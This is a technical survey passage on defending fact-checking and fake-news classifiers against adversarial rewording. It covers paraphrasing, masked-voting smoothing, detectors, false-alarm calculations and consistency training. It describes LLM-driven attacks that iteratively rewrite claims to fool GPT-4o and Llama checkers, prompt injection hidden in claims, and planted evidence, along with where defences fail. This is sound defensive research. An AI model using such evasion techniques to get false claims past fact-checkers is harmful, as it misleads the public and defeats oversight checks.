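In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested paraphrasing as a defence against attacks that rewrite the whole text. In their main tests, GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B served as both classifier and attacker, and the attacker had up to eight rounds of feedback. The guided version of the attack used separate steps to analyse the classifier's verdict and plan each rewrite, while the simpler version left the planning to the model that wrote the text. On false political statements from LIAR, an older PolitiFact collection, the guided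 version succeeded 65.5% of the time against GPT-4o and the simpler version 63.1%. Both succeeded every time against Llama.

The researchers then tested whether paraphrasing the attacker's text would restore the right verdict. The table gives the share of attacks that it stopped.

| Text | GPT-4o, guided attack | GPT-4o, simpler attack | Llama, guided attack | Llama, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
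| Political statements (LIAR) | 10.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Spam text messages | 21.6% | 40.0% | 16.4% | 21.1% |
| Other spam | 25.2% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 14.3% |
| Hate speech | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.4% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

The percentages for political statements are consistent with 7 successes in 241 attempts, or about 3%. Paraphrasing worked much better against prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction to the model in the text. It stopped 55% of those attacks on Llama with political statements, probably because a paraphrase tends to break up or drop the instruction.

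Simplification stopped 40% to 65% of the successful rewrites in the Bethany study, but any other rewording might have worked as well. The LIAR results are weak evidence that rewording alone is not enough, but the set-ups differed. Sultana and colleagues' classifiers judged each statement from its text and the details supplied with it, without searching for evidence. Systems that search may change their verdicts more easily when the wording changes.

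Some of the LIAR rewrites may also no longer make the original claim. The researchers read a sample and found that the attacking model sometimes inserted fictional scenarios and still received a high similarity score. A faithful paraphrase of such a rewrite would keep the fictional scenario, so the classifier's verdict would stay the same.

These rates were measured on attacked texts, so they do not show how paraphrasing affects honest claims. The closest figure is from the persuasion experiments, where neutral paraphrases lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on FEVER by 3.1 points. For a checker with 80% accuracy that lost as much and faced attacks as successful as those on GPT-4o, paraphrasing would be worthwhile only if at least 37% of incoming claims were rewrites from the guided attack, or 76% from the simpler one.

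Paraphrasing the claim also does little when an attacker has tampered with the evidence. When He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, planted false documents in the collection that DEFAME searches, paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate only from 42.4% to 39.4%.

### Many altered copies and one vote

Randomised smoothing doesn't try to recover the original claim. The system makes many copies of the claim, masks or replaces random words in each, gets a verdict on every copy and returns the majority verdict. Three masked copies of the school claim might look like this:

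- The ___ closed four ___ schools ___ ___
- ___ city ___ ___ public schools last ___
- The city closed ___ ___ ___ ___ year

If an attacker had replaced "closed" with "shuttered", the second copy would not contain the change. If enough copies lack it, the vote should give the same result as for the original claim.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replaced words with random synonyms. Their method can guarantee that swapping in other synonyms will not change the verdict, but the defender has to know which synonyms the attacker might use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, considered that requirement unrealistic and masked words instead. Their method, RanMASK, has a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker replaces a word with, including a misspelling.

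### What the vote guarantees

Suppose a claim has *n* words, each copy keeps *s* of them at random, and the attacker has replaced *d* words. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Then

share of copies that hide every changed word = C(*n* − *d*, *s*) ÷ C(*n*, *s*)

If each copy of a 20-word claim keeps 6 words, one changed word is hidden in 14/20 of the copies, or 70%. Two changed words are both hidden in 14/20 × 13/19 of the copies, or 48%.

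A copy that hides every changed word is identical to the matching copy of the original claim, so the classifier gives both the same verdict. Only the other copies can change their votes. In the worst case, they all voted for the winning verdict before the attack and all vote against it afterwards. The verdict is therefore safe if

majority before the attack − share of copies that show a changed word > 50%

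| Changed words out of 20 | Copies that hide them all | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | more than 80% |
| 2 | 48% | more than 102%, so impossible |
| 5 | 13% | impossible |
| 12 | 0.07% | impossible |

Zeng and colleagues use a less pessimistic bound, which allows for the possibility that some affected copies may have already voted against the winning verdict. If the affected copies had supported that verdict as often as the rest, a majority above 71% would be enough for one changed word, but no majority would be enough for two.

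The system also has to estimate the majority from a limited number of copies. With the statistical method Zeng and colleagues use, ten unanimous copies show only that the true majority is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Establishing a majority above 80% takes 14 unanimous copies, or about 820 matching votes out of 1,000.

A whole-sentence rewrite far exceeds these limits. If it changes 12 of the 20 words, only about one copy in 1,400 hides all the changes. The proof also compares the two texts position by position, so it doesn't apply if the attacker adds or removes words. The convoluted version of the school claim had 13 words and the plain one had 8, so the guarantee doesn't cover that pair. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives guarantees that also cover added and deleted words, but a rewrite that replaces most of a sentence involves many such edits.

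An operator could extend the guarantee by masking more words. With only 2 of the 20 words kept, the verdict would be safe against five changed words if the majority exceeded 95%. But two words are rarely enough to check a claim. Zeng and colleagues could guarantee more than half of their AG News verdicts against any five changed words because four words from a news item are often enough to tell sport from business. On the shorter film review extracts of SST-2, they could guarantee more than half of the verdicts against only two changed words.

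### When one word decides the truth

The guarantee has a further drawback for fact-checking, because it applies to any replacement, including one that changes the truth of the claim.

Suppose the truth of a 20-word claim depends on one number. If each copy keeps 6 words, 70% of the copies omit the number, and those copies are the same whether the number is right or wrong. If the classifier labels more than 80% of the copies "true" when the number is right, it must still label more than 50% "true" when the number is wrong, so the majority vote is guaranteed to accept the false claim.

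It can judge both versions correctly only if the votes on copies without the number are split. In that case, the majority for the true version can't exceed 80%, and there is no guarantee. If the system can also answer "not enough information", a careful classifier should give that answer whenever the deciding number is missing, and that answer would win the vote with 70%.

The operator could exempt numbers and names from masking, as a simplifier can protect them. The system could then distinguish "four" from "six", but any change the attacker made to a number or name would appear in every copy, so the guarantee would not cover it. Random synonym replacement mostly leaves numbers and names alone, although synonyms can also differ in meaning.

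### What voting cost in tests

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* also tested two voting defences. On MNLI, SAFER lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.0%, while TextFooler's success rate only fell from 98.9% to 98.3%. At those rates, SAFER would be worth using only if about 93% of inputs were attacks.

The other defence, SampleShielder, deletes random parts of the text before each vote. It lowered clean accuracy on MNLI to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On AG News, accuracy fell by only 4.1 points, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 81.8% to 47.4%. A news topic can often be recognised from fragments, but a single word may determine whether one sentence contradicts another, or whether evidence supports a claim.

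How much accuracy RanMASK loses on clean text depends on the task and on how much of the text it masks. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, the losses were small on three collections, but with 95% of the words masked, accuracy on IMDB reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. RanMASK's protection also varies, and in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), an attack called MAYA still succeeded against it 78.0% of the time on AG News.

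Some of the measured protection may come from interfering with the attack software. Many word-level attacks change one word at a time and use the classifier's score to judge whether each change helped. Random masking makes the score fluctuate, which obscures the effect of each change, but averaging over more copies steadies it again. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), a classifier trained on randomly masked text resisted attacks best with a single copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. Li and colleagues also found no further benefit beyond ten repaired copies, and suggest the same explanation. The attackers in the Bethany study saw only "true" or "false", so a defence that works by disturbing scores may be less effective against them.

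*RobustMask* (2025) applies masking and voting to search. It is meant to stop someone from changing a document's ranking by altering a few of its words, so it protects against tampered documents rather than reworded claims.

### Voting with large language models

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapted voting to large language models. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
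2. The system makes 1,000 copies and replaces some of the remaining words with synonyms, mostly from a dictionary database.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group, to get rid of substitutions that don't fit.
4. A language model judges the copies that are left, and the majority verdict wins.

Like simplification, the first step can remove padding and hedges, but it only deletes words. Wang and colleagues ran the system with and without this step on Vicuna, a small open model from 2023. TextBugger changes words and characters, while DeepWordBug changes only characters.

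| Task | Version | Clean accuracy | TextBugger's success rate | DeepWordBug's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | Without compression | 85.0% | 32.7% | 28.5% |
| News topics (AG News) | With compression | 84.3% | 29.8% | 26.9% |
| Film review extracts (SST-2) | Without compression | 91.0% | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| Film review extracts (SST-2) | With compression | 91.0% | 41.3% | 31.2% |

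Compression lowered the attack success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. It also lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on news but did not change it on reviews. On news, the break-even share is therefore about 26% for TextBugger and 45% for DeepWordBug. These figures apply only to the compression step. The comparison has no results for Vicuna without a defence, so the whole system's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

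Compression could do more harm to claims. Wang and colleagues accept that it may occasionally remove informative words. The truth of a claim can depend on words like "some", "at least" or "reportedly", which a model could easily rank as unimportant.

The researchers also calculated how many changed words the guarantee covers, this time with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, and found an average of 3.51 for news items, 1.58 for film review extracts and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The GSM8K figure is probably the best guide to claims that depend on exact numbers.

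Even that figure may be too high, because the system doesn't quite match the proof. The proof requires that a copy with the attacker's word hidden be identical to the matching copy of the original. But CluCERT replaces the hidden word with a synonym, and a synonym of the attacker's word may differ from a synonym of the original word. Wang and colleagues also replace a worst-case probability in the proof with an estimate that assumes independence. The guarantee counts changes in the compressed text, so it doesn't cover a rewrite that leads the model to keep different words.

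### Model calls per claim

The defences differ greatly in how much work they require. The table assumes that the system searches for evidence once, using the original claim.

| Defence | Calls to alter the text | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained rewriter | 1, to a small model | 1 |
| Paraphrasing by a language model | 1 | 1 |
| Masking and refilling | 10, to BERT | 10 |
| CluCERT | Several, to rank the words | Up to 1,000 |

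Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the masked words. CluCERT makes the copies faster, but the language model still has to judge them. At the GPT-4o prices quoted for simplification, a short call costs about a fifth of a cent, so 1,000 verdicts would cost about $2 per claim, and more if each call included long passages of evidence.

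An operator who doesn't need a guarantee could vote over far fewer copies, but voting helps only when most of them lead to the right verdict. Suppose each altered copy of a rewritten claim had an independent 65% chance of getting the right verdict, the share of rewrites that simplification stopped on ICL. A majority of nine copies would then be right 83% of the time. If the chance were 10%, the best result for paraphrasing on LIAR, the majority would be right only 0.1% of the time, and a single paraphrase would do better. Copies tend to succeed or fail together, so voting would make less difference in practice. When the copies disagree, the operator can treat the split as a warning instead of following the majority.

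## Flagging suspicious claims and comparing verdicts

When different wordings of a claim get different verdicts, the verdict depends on the wording, and an operator can act on that warning without changing the claim or the classifier. Some checks look for suspicious wording in the claim itself, while others run several versions of the claim through the system and compare the verdicts. Both kinds of check flag claims, and the operator has to decide what to do with them, since most will usually not have been written to fool the classifier.

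### Rare words and surprising text

Word-level attacks often leave odd phrasing. In an example from *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021), TextFooler changed "research firm Secunia warned" to "investigation firm Secunia warn". FGWS, a detector from 2021, looks for unusual words like these. It replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's answer changes enough.

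Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023), in *VoteTRANS*, tested FGWS on equal numbers of attacked and original texts. They report the share of attacks it detected and its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that were right. When the two groups are the same size, the false-alarm rate follows from those figures:

false-alarm rate = 2 × detection rate ÷ F1 − detection rate − 1

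The test texts closest to claims in length were film review sentences, which averaged 19 words. FGWS detected 67.8% of those that a synonym attack called PWWS had altered, and its F1 score of 78.9% implies that it also flagged about 4% of the originals. Against BAE, which picks replacement words that suit the context, it detected only 18.5% and flagged about 7% of the originals.

An attacker can also avoid rare words. Wang, Xiong and He let five attacks test their changes against the FGWS detector while searching for a wording that worked. Accuracy on the attacked news items was then 43% to 51%, compared with 35% to 44% with no detector.

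Perplexity is a more general measure of odd wording. It depends on the probability that a language model gives to each token, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of each token))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. A filter that flags high perplexity is a reasonable defense against clumsy synonyms, but in the Bethany study it would probably flag more original claims than rewrites. The originals had an average perplexity of 207, while the successful rewrites averaged 73 to 111, depending on which system they fooled.

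Bethany and colleagues connect the low scores with earlier findings that language models find machine-written text easier to predict. The rewrites were also longer, which gives the model more context for each word. The reported scores are averages, which a few very unusual claims can raise a lot, so they don't show what share of claims a particular cut-off would flag. An operator could reverse the filter to flag text that is too predictable, but the filter would then mostly detect machine writing.

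### Readability and machine writing

A readability filter could catch some rewritten claims, because successful rewrites were harder to read than the originals, scoring about 40 on Flesch Reading Ease against 64. But an honest claim can score far lower than either. "The legislature approved additional funding for rural hospitals" has 8 words and 19 syllables, so it scores −2.

The Bethany study doesn't report how widely the scores vary, so estimating this filter's false-alarm rate requires an assumption about their spread. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would catch 73% of the successful rewrites and wrongly flag 27% of the originals. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 5% of the originals would catch about a third of the rewrites. False alarms would mainly affect people who write about law,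 medicine or science, and careful speakers who qualify what they say.

A filter for machine writing would flag honest people who use a language model to translate a post or correct its grammar, and it would miss misleading rewrites written by hand. It would also have to run before any simplifier, because all of the simplifier's output is machine-written. Bethany and colleagues tested neither kind of filter, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate for either.

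Detectors that read only the text can also learn one attacker's habits and little else. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, trained BERT-large to tell original texts from synonym attacks, and it was right 89% to 93% of the time. But the attack kept reusing the same replacement words. When the researchers stopped it from doing so, BERT-large scored 51% to 64%, and a detector based on the complexity of the text scored 51% to 53%, where guessing would score 50%. (The training sets were also smaller in that test, which may explain some of the fall.)

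People judging by the wording alone did little better. Eleven raters read 50 attacked texts and their originals, and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They recognised the attacked texts with 62.1% accuracy on average, and agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance.

### Comparing verdicts across versions

A consistency check tests whether the verdict stays the same when a claim is reworded. The idea comes from image classification. Feature squeezing, a defence from 2017, reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths it, then compares the classifier's output before and after. A large difference suggests that the first output depended on fine details that an attacker may have planted. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) class detecting manipulated inputs as one of three main types of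 defence, alongside hiding the information that attackers use to find weak points and training the classifier to resist attacks.

*Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019), a later paper on images, describes a second classifier that learns from the whole spread of probabilities across altered copies of an image, not just the majority verdict. This classifier recovered the right label more often than voting did in most of the tests on handwritten digits. For a fact-checking system, a fall in confidence from 95% to 55% when a claim is altered could likewise be a useful warning, even if the verdict stays the same.

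To check a text claim, the system can classify the original, a simplified version and a few paraphrases, then count how many of the altered versions get a different verdict from the original. The operator chooses how much disagreement triggers a flag. Suppose each altered version has a 50% chance of getting a different verdict if the claim is a rewrite that fooled the classifier, and a 3% chance if the claim is honest.

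| Altered versions | Flag the claim if | Successful rewrites flagged | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it disagrees | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | at least one disagrees | 88% | 9% |
| 3 | at least two disagree | 50% | 0.3% |
| 5 | at least two disagree | 81% | 0.8% |

These figures are accurate only if errors on different versions of a claim are independent. Versions of the same claim tend to produce the same errors, so extra versions will help less than the table shows.

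The simplification results give a rough estimate of how many successful rewrites a consistency check would flag. Simplifying changed the verdict on 48% to 65% of the rewrites that had fooled the three modern systems, so comparing the verdicts before and after would have flagged them. For ClaimBuster, the share would be at least 40%. It could be higher because some verdicts may have changed from "true" to "not enough information", which would be flagged but still count as wrong. Paraphrasing would have flagged far fewer rewrites of the political statements in the Sultana experiments, where it changed the verdict on at most 10% of the successful ones.

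Nobody has reported how often simplification changes these systems' verdicts on honest claims, but other results suggest a minimum false-alarm rate. In experiments by Leite and colleagues, neutral paraphrases lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on FEVER by 3.1 points, so they changed at least 3.1% of its verdicts, and probably more. Some systems' verdicts also vary between runs on the same unaltered claims, as ICL's seem to have done.

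Sometimes the paraphrase makes a different claim. Leite and colleagues gave their rewriting model an example in which a senator who "voted for the amendment" becomes one who "supported the amendment". A senator can support an amendment in speeches and then miss the vote, so two different verdicts could both be right.

There is little evidence on newer models. The eleven open models' accuracy held steady on polished scientific claims, which is encouraging, but this can happen even when some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

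### Four detectors and their false alarms

Wang, Xiong and He propose a detector, RS&V, that makes 25 copies of a text and replaces many of the words in each with random synonyms, leaving very common words alone. It adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies and flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the one the classifier gave the original text. Using the label with the highest total raised a small classifier's accuracy on news items under attack by TextFooler from 24.8% to 86.0%. Accuracy with RS&V was still 81% to 89% when attackers could test their changes against the detector.

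With RS&V, accuracy on untouched text fell by at most 0.9 points, and it rose in three of nine tests. These changes don't measure the false-alarm rate, because flags that corrected wrong answers offset flags that spoiled right ones. The copies can also be close to nonsense, as when "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk". A classifier can still label that item as technology, but comparing such a sentence with evidence would be much harder.

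Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, compare two classifiers instead of two wordings. Some attacks fool both, so the researchers also measure how far apart the classifiers' probabilities are:

divergence = sum over all answers of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the first and second classifier give to an answer. In one example, both classifiers wrongly called a favourable film review negative, one with 96.6% confidence and the other with 68.1%. The divergence is 0.966 × ln(0.966 ÷ 0.681) + 0.034 × ln(0.034 ÷ 0.319), or about 0.26. This was above the threshold of 0.11, so the system flagged the review even though the classifiers agreed.

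The attack in that example translates a text into another language and back, which can change the whole sentence. It is the only sentence-level attack in the main tests of these four detectors, and it is fairly mild compared with the rewrites in the Bethany study.

The published "false positive rate" for this method is the share of flags that fell on normal texts. An operator needs the share of normal texts that the detector flags, which can be calculated because the test used equal numbers of normal and attacked texts. If the detector catches 88% of attacks and 19% of its flags are wrong, it flags 0.88 × 0.19 ÷ 0.81, or 21%, of normal texts. The table gives averages over three collections of reviews and news, and each range covers attacks on two classifiers.

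| Attack | Different answers: attacks detected | Different answers: normal texts flagged | Divergence added: attacks detected | Divergence added: normal texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 52–54% | 5–9% | 76–77% | 20–28% |
| TextBugger (synonyms only) | 69–75% | 5–9% | 86–88% | 22–29% |
| TextFooler | 60–65% | 6–7% | 84% | 22–31% |

Adding the divergence test caught over 40% more of the translated texts, but it flagged three to four times as many normal ones.

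SEPP compares the outputs of five classifiers. A small neural network learns to tell attacked texts from originals using the gaps between the target classifier's confidence and that of the others, and the number of classifiers that disagree with the target. Its accuracy was 94% to 98%, and 90% to 96% when the replacement words were new to it. SEPP reports no separate false-alarm rate. Since half the texts were originals, an accuracy of 96% could mean a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 8%.

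VoteTRANS changes one word at a time. It tries a set of replacements for each word and collects the predictions of the target classifier and, optionally, a supporting one. It flags the text if, for any word, the majority prediction differs from the original or the vote is tied. The table shows results against PWWS, with false-alarm rates calculated using the same formula as for FGWS.

| Text | Average length | Attacks detected | Originals flagged |
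|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 236 words | 98.4% | 5% |
| News items | 39 words | 97.6% | 7% |
| Film review sentences | 19 words | 88.0% | 22% |

The last row is probably the best guide to claims, which are only one or two sentences long. In a short text, each word carries more of the meaning, so replacing one is more likely to change a correct answer. Original texts also take longer to check than attacked ones, because VoteTRANS stops as soon as it finds a conflict. With a supporting classifier, it took about 4 times as long on original review sentences as on attacked ones, and about 18 times as long on original news items as on attacked ones.

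The tests of RS&V, SEPP and VoteTRANS used only attacks that change words or characters. None of the four detectors had to judge a claim against evidence.

### How many flags are right

Suppose 10,000 claims arrive and 2% of them are adversarial rewrites. A check that catches 70% of the rewrites flags 140 of the 200. If it also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, that adds 490 false alarms. Of the 630 flags, only 22% are right, and 60 rewrites get through. With *p* as the share of claims that are rewrites,

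share of flags that are right = *p* × detection rate ÷ (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.4% for half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. The table applies the formula to some of the measured rates, assuming that rates measured on reviews and news also hold for claims.

| Check | Attacks detected | False alarms | Flags per 10,000 claims | Flags that are right |
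|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 5% | 630 | 140 (22%) |
| FGWS, short sentences under BAE | 18.5% | 7% | 723 | 37 (5%) |
| VoteTRANS, short sentences under PWWS | 88% | 22% | 2,332 | 176 (8%) |
| Two classifiers, different answers, translated texts | 54% | 5% | 598 | 108 (18%) |
| Two classifiers, divergence added, translated texts | 76% | 20% | 2,112 | 152 (7%) |

These shares are too high if many of the rewrites fail to fool the system. The researchers measured detection mostly on attacks that had worked, and a rewrite that still gets the right verdict doesn't need a flag. If only 30% of the 200 rewrites fool the system, the invented check would catch 42 of those 60, and about 8% of its flags would be useful.

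However, a false alarm can still catch a wrong verdict. SEPP's design relies on the finding that honest texts a classifier gets wrong look much like attacked ones, because other classifiers disagree about them too. If the fact-checking system is right about 80% of honest claims and the 490 false alarms are spread evenly across right and wrong verdicts, 98 of them mark verdicts that were wrong anyway. The number would be higher if the check flags unreliable verdicts more often, as SEPP does. An operator who cares about all errors should therefore count how many flagged verdicts are wrong, whatever the cause.

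### What can follow a flag

Sending flagged claims to a person is the most reliable option if the reviewer looks at the evidence, since the raters in the SEPP study could barely recognise attacks from the wording. But at ten minutes per claim, reviewing the 630 flags takes 105 hours, or 45 minutes for each rewrite caught. Counting the 98 other wrong verdicts as well brings this down to about 26 minutes per error.

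*Alert-ME* (2023) describes a system that reduces the number of human reviews by replacing suspicious words in a flagged text and running the detector again. If the new version looks clean and the classifier's answer has changed, no one needs to review it. If the new version looks more suspicious, it goes to a reviewer. For claims, the operator would also have to check that the new words had not changed the claim's meaning.

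Abstention, or withholding the verdict on a flagged claim, needs no staff. In the example, it prevents 238 wrong verdicts (140 on rewrites and 98 on honest claims) but also removes 392 correct ones, which lowers clean accuracy by 4 percentage points. Since 38% of the 630 flagged verdicts were wrong, abstention is worthwhile if a missing verdict does less than 38% as much harm as a wrong one. With a detector that raises many false alarms, it would be worthwhile only if missing verdicts were almost harmless.

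Rejecting flagged texts may not be harmless, because someone spreading a false claim may be satisfied if it circulates without a "false" label. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker could flood a system with suspicious texts until rejecting them amounts to shutting down the service. The same flood would overwhelm human reviewers. Their own system instead rewords flagged texts and takes a vote, which gave the right answer for 81% to 85% of the news items it had flagged by mistake.

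A second fact-checking system can check the flagged claims if its errors differ from those of the first. An expensive system can be practical here because it handles only a fraction of the traffic. If it cost ten times as much per claim as the first, using it on only the 630 flagged claims would raise the total bill by 63%, compared with 1,000% for using it on every claim.

The second system helps less if the rewrites that fool the first also fool it. In the Dong experiments, 20% to 55% of the texts that TextBugger had altered to fool one classifier also fooled another with a different design. The rewrites that Ou, Chen and colleagues developed against one fact-checking system also lowered the accuracy of three others by 15 to 25 points. Bethany and colleagues did not test whether a rewrite that fooled one of their four systems would fool the rest.

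### When agreement misleads

A consistency check misses a rewrite if every version leads to the same wrong verdict. If a rewrite no longer names the Malaysian plover, its paraphrases won't either, and none of the searches will find the right page. Planted evidence has a similar effect. Paraphrasing stopped few of the attacks in the FACT2FICTION experiments, so the original and the paraphrase would usually have led to the same wrong verdict.

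Heavily hedged rewrites, such as the one of the flu rumour, can pass because every faithful version may be literally true.

Agreement between verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a claim has not been rewritten. In the example with 630 flags, 60 of the 9,370 claims that pass are still rewrites. The share of rewrites falls from 2% of all claims to about 0.6% of those that pass, which is useful, but a label such as "verified by several checks" would overstate the evidence.

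A consistency check can also raise false alarms if the system's verdicts on honest claims vary from run to run. Searching once and judging every version of the claim against the same evidence removes some of this variation, but the check then can't detect that the original wording made the search fail. Separate searches can detect this, but they cause more false alarms.

Before setting a threshold, an operator can submit a sample of unaltered claims several times, word for word, and count how often the verdict changes. If it changes on 4% of them, a check that flags any disagreement will have a false-alarm rate of at least about 4%, even without paraphrasing. The operator can then submit paraphrased and simplified versions of the same claims to measure how much each kind of rewording adds to that rate. The operator needs to repeat these measurements periodically because the right threshold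 can shift as the incoming claims and the underlying models change.

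## Training the classifier on rewritten text

A consistency check runs the classifier on several versions of every incoming claim. An operator who controls the classifier can instead compare versions during training, teaching it to give the same verdict however a claim is worded. Most experiments with this defence use fake-news detectors, which label a whole article real or fake, usually without searching for evidence.

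### The procedure and the loss

A language model rewrites each training claim in ways that should not affect whether it is true. Each rewrite is added to the training data with the same label as the original. The training loss penalizes the classifier for wrong verdicts and for verdicts that differ between versions of the same claim.

Let *x*₀ be the original claim, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ its *k* rewrites, *y* the correct verdict and *p*ᵢ the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible verdicts on version *i*. The loss for one claim is

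loss = average of −ln *p*ᵢ(*y*) over all versions + λ × average of D(*p*₀, *p*ᵢ) over the rewrites

The first term grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct verdict. D is the divergence that Dong and colleagues used to compare two classifiers. Here it compares the probabilities that one classifier gives for the original and the rewrite, and it is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much weight this agreement gets.

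Suppose a classifier gives "false" a probability of 90% on a false claim but only 60% on its one rewrite. The first part of the loss is the average of −ln(0.9) = 0.105 and −ln(0.6) = 0.511, or 0.308. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or 0.226. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.534. If the rewrite also got 90%, the loss would be 0.105.

The penalty for disagreement can't work alone, because a classifier that answers "true" to every claim incurs no penalty. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about medical images gave the same answer to every question when it was trained only for consistency.

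It is less clear how much the penalty improves on training with the rewrites alone. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) argues that extra paraphrases show a classifier more wordings but do not explicitly require it to treat them alike. But in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), which concerns sorting user requests by intent, adding altered copies and a consistency penalty changed accuracy from 91.56% to 90.92%, a difference within noise. The original training method already pulled examples with the same label together, which may explain why the penalty made little difference.

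### When a rewrite needs a different label

If a rewrite changes whether a claim is true but keeps the original label, the classifier trains on a wrong label. For example, if a language model corrects the date in a false claim and the operator still labels the result "false", the classifier learns to reject a true claim. Cen and colleagues found that most of the rewrites that fooled their checkers no longer made the original false claim, so an operator should check that rewrites still make the original claim before training on them. These checks can be slow because nobody is waiting for a verdict during training.

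A classifier must also learn which small changes alter whether a claim is true. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, changed the numbers in true claims from QuanTemp to make the claims false. They then tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on both versions with the correct evidence supplied. When trained only on unaltered claims, the model classified 95.8% of the unaltered true claims correctly but only 8.7% of the altered ones. Adding altered claims to the training data raised accuracy on the altered claims to 97.7% and lowered accuracy on the unaltered true claims to 93.2%, a loss of seven claims out of 264.

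The protection did not always extend to types of alteration missing from the training data. One type hid the number in a claim behind symbols, which the researchers counted as making the claim false. A model trained on every other type recognised 13.4% of these claims. A model trained on every type except writing numbers in another form, such as words, recognised 62.0% of the claims altered that way.

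Most of these alterations changed whether the claim was true, so they are not adversarial rewrites. They show why a penalty for disagreement must be balanced with examples where an edit changes the correct label. A classifier that learns only to ignore changes may also ignore a changed number. *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection* describes one remedy, which pairs claims about the same document that have opposite labels and trains the model to separate them.

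### Results on news articles

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), Wu, Guo and Hooi introduced SheepDog, a detector trained on articles in both sober and sensational tones. They tested it on PolitiFact (450 political articles), GossipCop (7,916 articles about celebrities) and LUN (7,500 articles, whose fake half consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda). To attack it, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of a respected news outlet and real ones in the style of a tabloid.

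The study's often-cited fall of "up to 38%" is a drop of 38 points in F1, which here gives real and fake articles equal weight. It comes from testing Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model with no training for the task, on the LUN dataset. Detectors that the researchers had trained for the task lost about 3 to 32 points.

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) examines attacks that change the emotional tone of news articles. Making real articles negative and fake ones positive lowered RoBERTa's F1 on PolitiFact from 81.3 to 59.8. The paper's defence, AdSent, uses a language model to rewrite every article in a neutral tone, both for training and before each verdict, so it is partly an input transformation.

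*MANTIS* (2026) combines three kinds of change: writing style, emotion, and framing, meaning whether an article presents itself as public information or as something to share and react to. GPT-5-mini wrote six versions of each training article, two for each kind. At every training step, the system finds the version that the classifier currently handles worst and trains on it together with the original:

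loss = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst version

In this formula, λ was about 0.7 on both collections.

The table gives F1 before and after the defence. The "before" score for SheepDog comes from a RoBERTa classifier trained on ordinary articles, and the one for MANTIS comes from Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of training. The one for AdSent comes from Llama-3.1-8B with no training for the task, so that comparison favours the defence.

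| Defence | Articles | Attack | Untouched articles, before → after | Attacked articles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | PolitiFact | Publisher style | 87.4 → 88.4 | 76.2 → 81.0 |
| SheepDog | GossipCop | Publisher style | 74.1 → 75.8 | 71.0 → 74.5 |
| SheepDog | LUN | Publisher style | 82.1 → 93.0 | 52.5 → 85.6 |
| AdSent | PolitiFact | Neutral tone | 72.7 → 89.9 | 59.3 → 87.8 |
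| AdSent | GossipCop | Neutral tone | 54.4 → not reported | 48.7 → 78.3 |
| MANTIS | PolitiFact | Style | 93.0 → 93.5 | 88.7 → 90.7 |
| MANTIS | PolitiFact | Emotion | 93.0 → 93.5 | 91.8 → 92.6 |
| MANTIS | PolitiFact | Framing | 93.0 → 93.5 | 89.1 → 90.0 |
| MANTIS | GossipCop | Style | 77.7 → 78.6 | 75.3 → 77.4 |
| MANTIS | GossipCop | Emotion | 77.7 → 78.6 | 76.2 → 78.3 |
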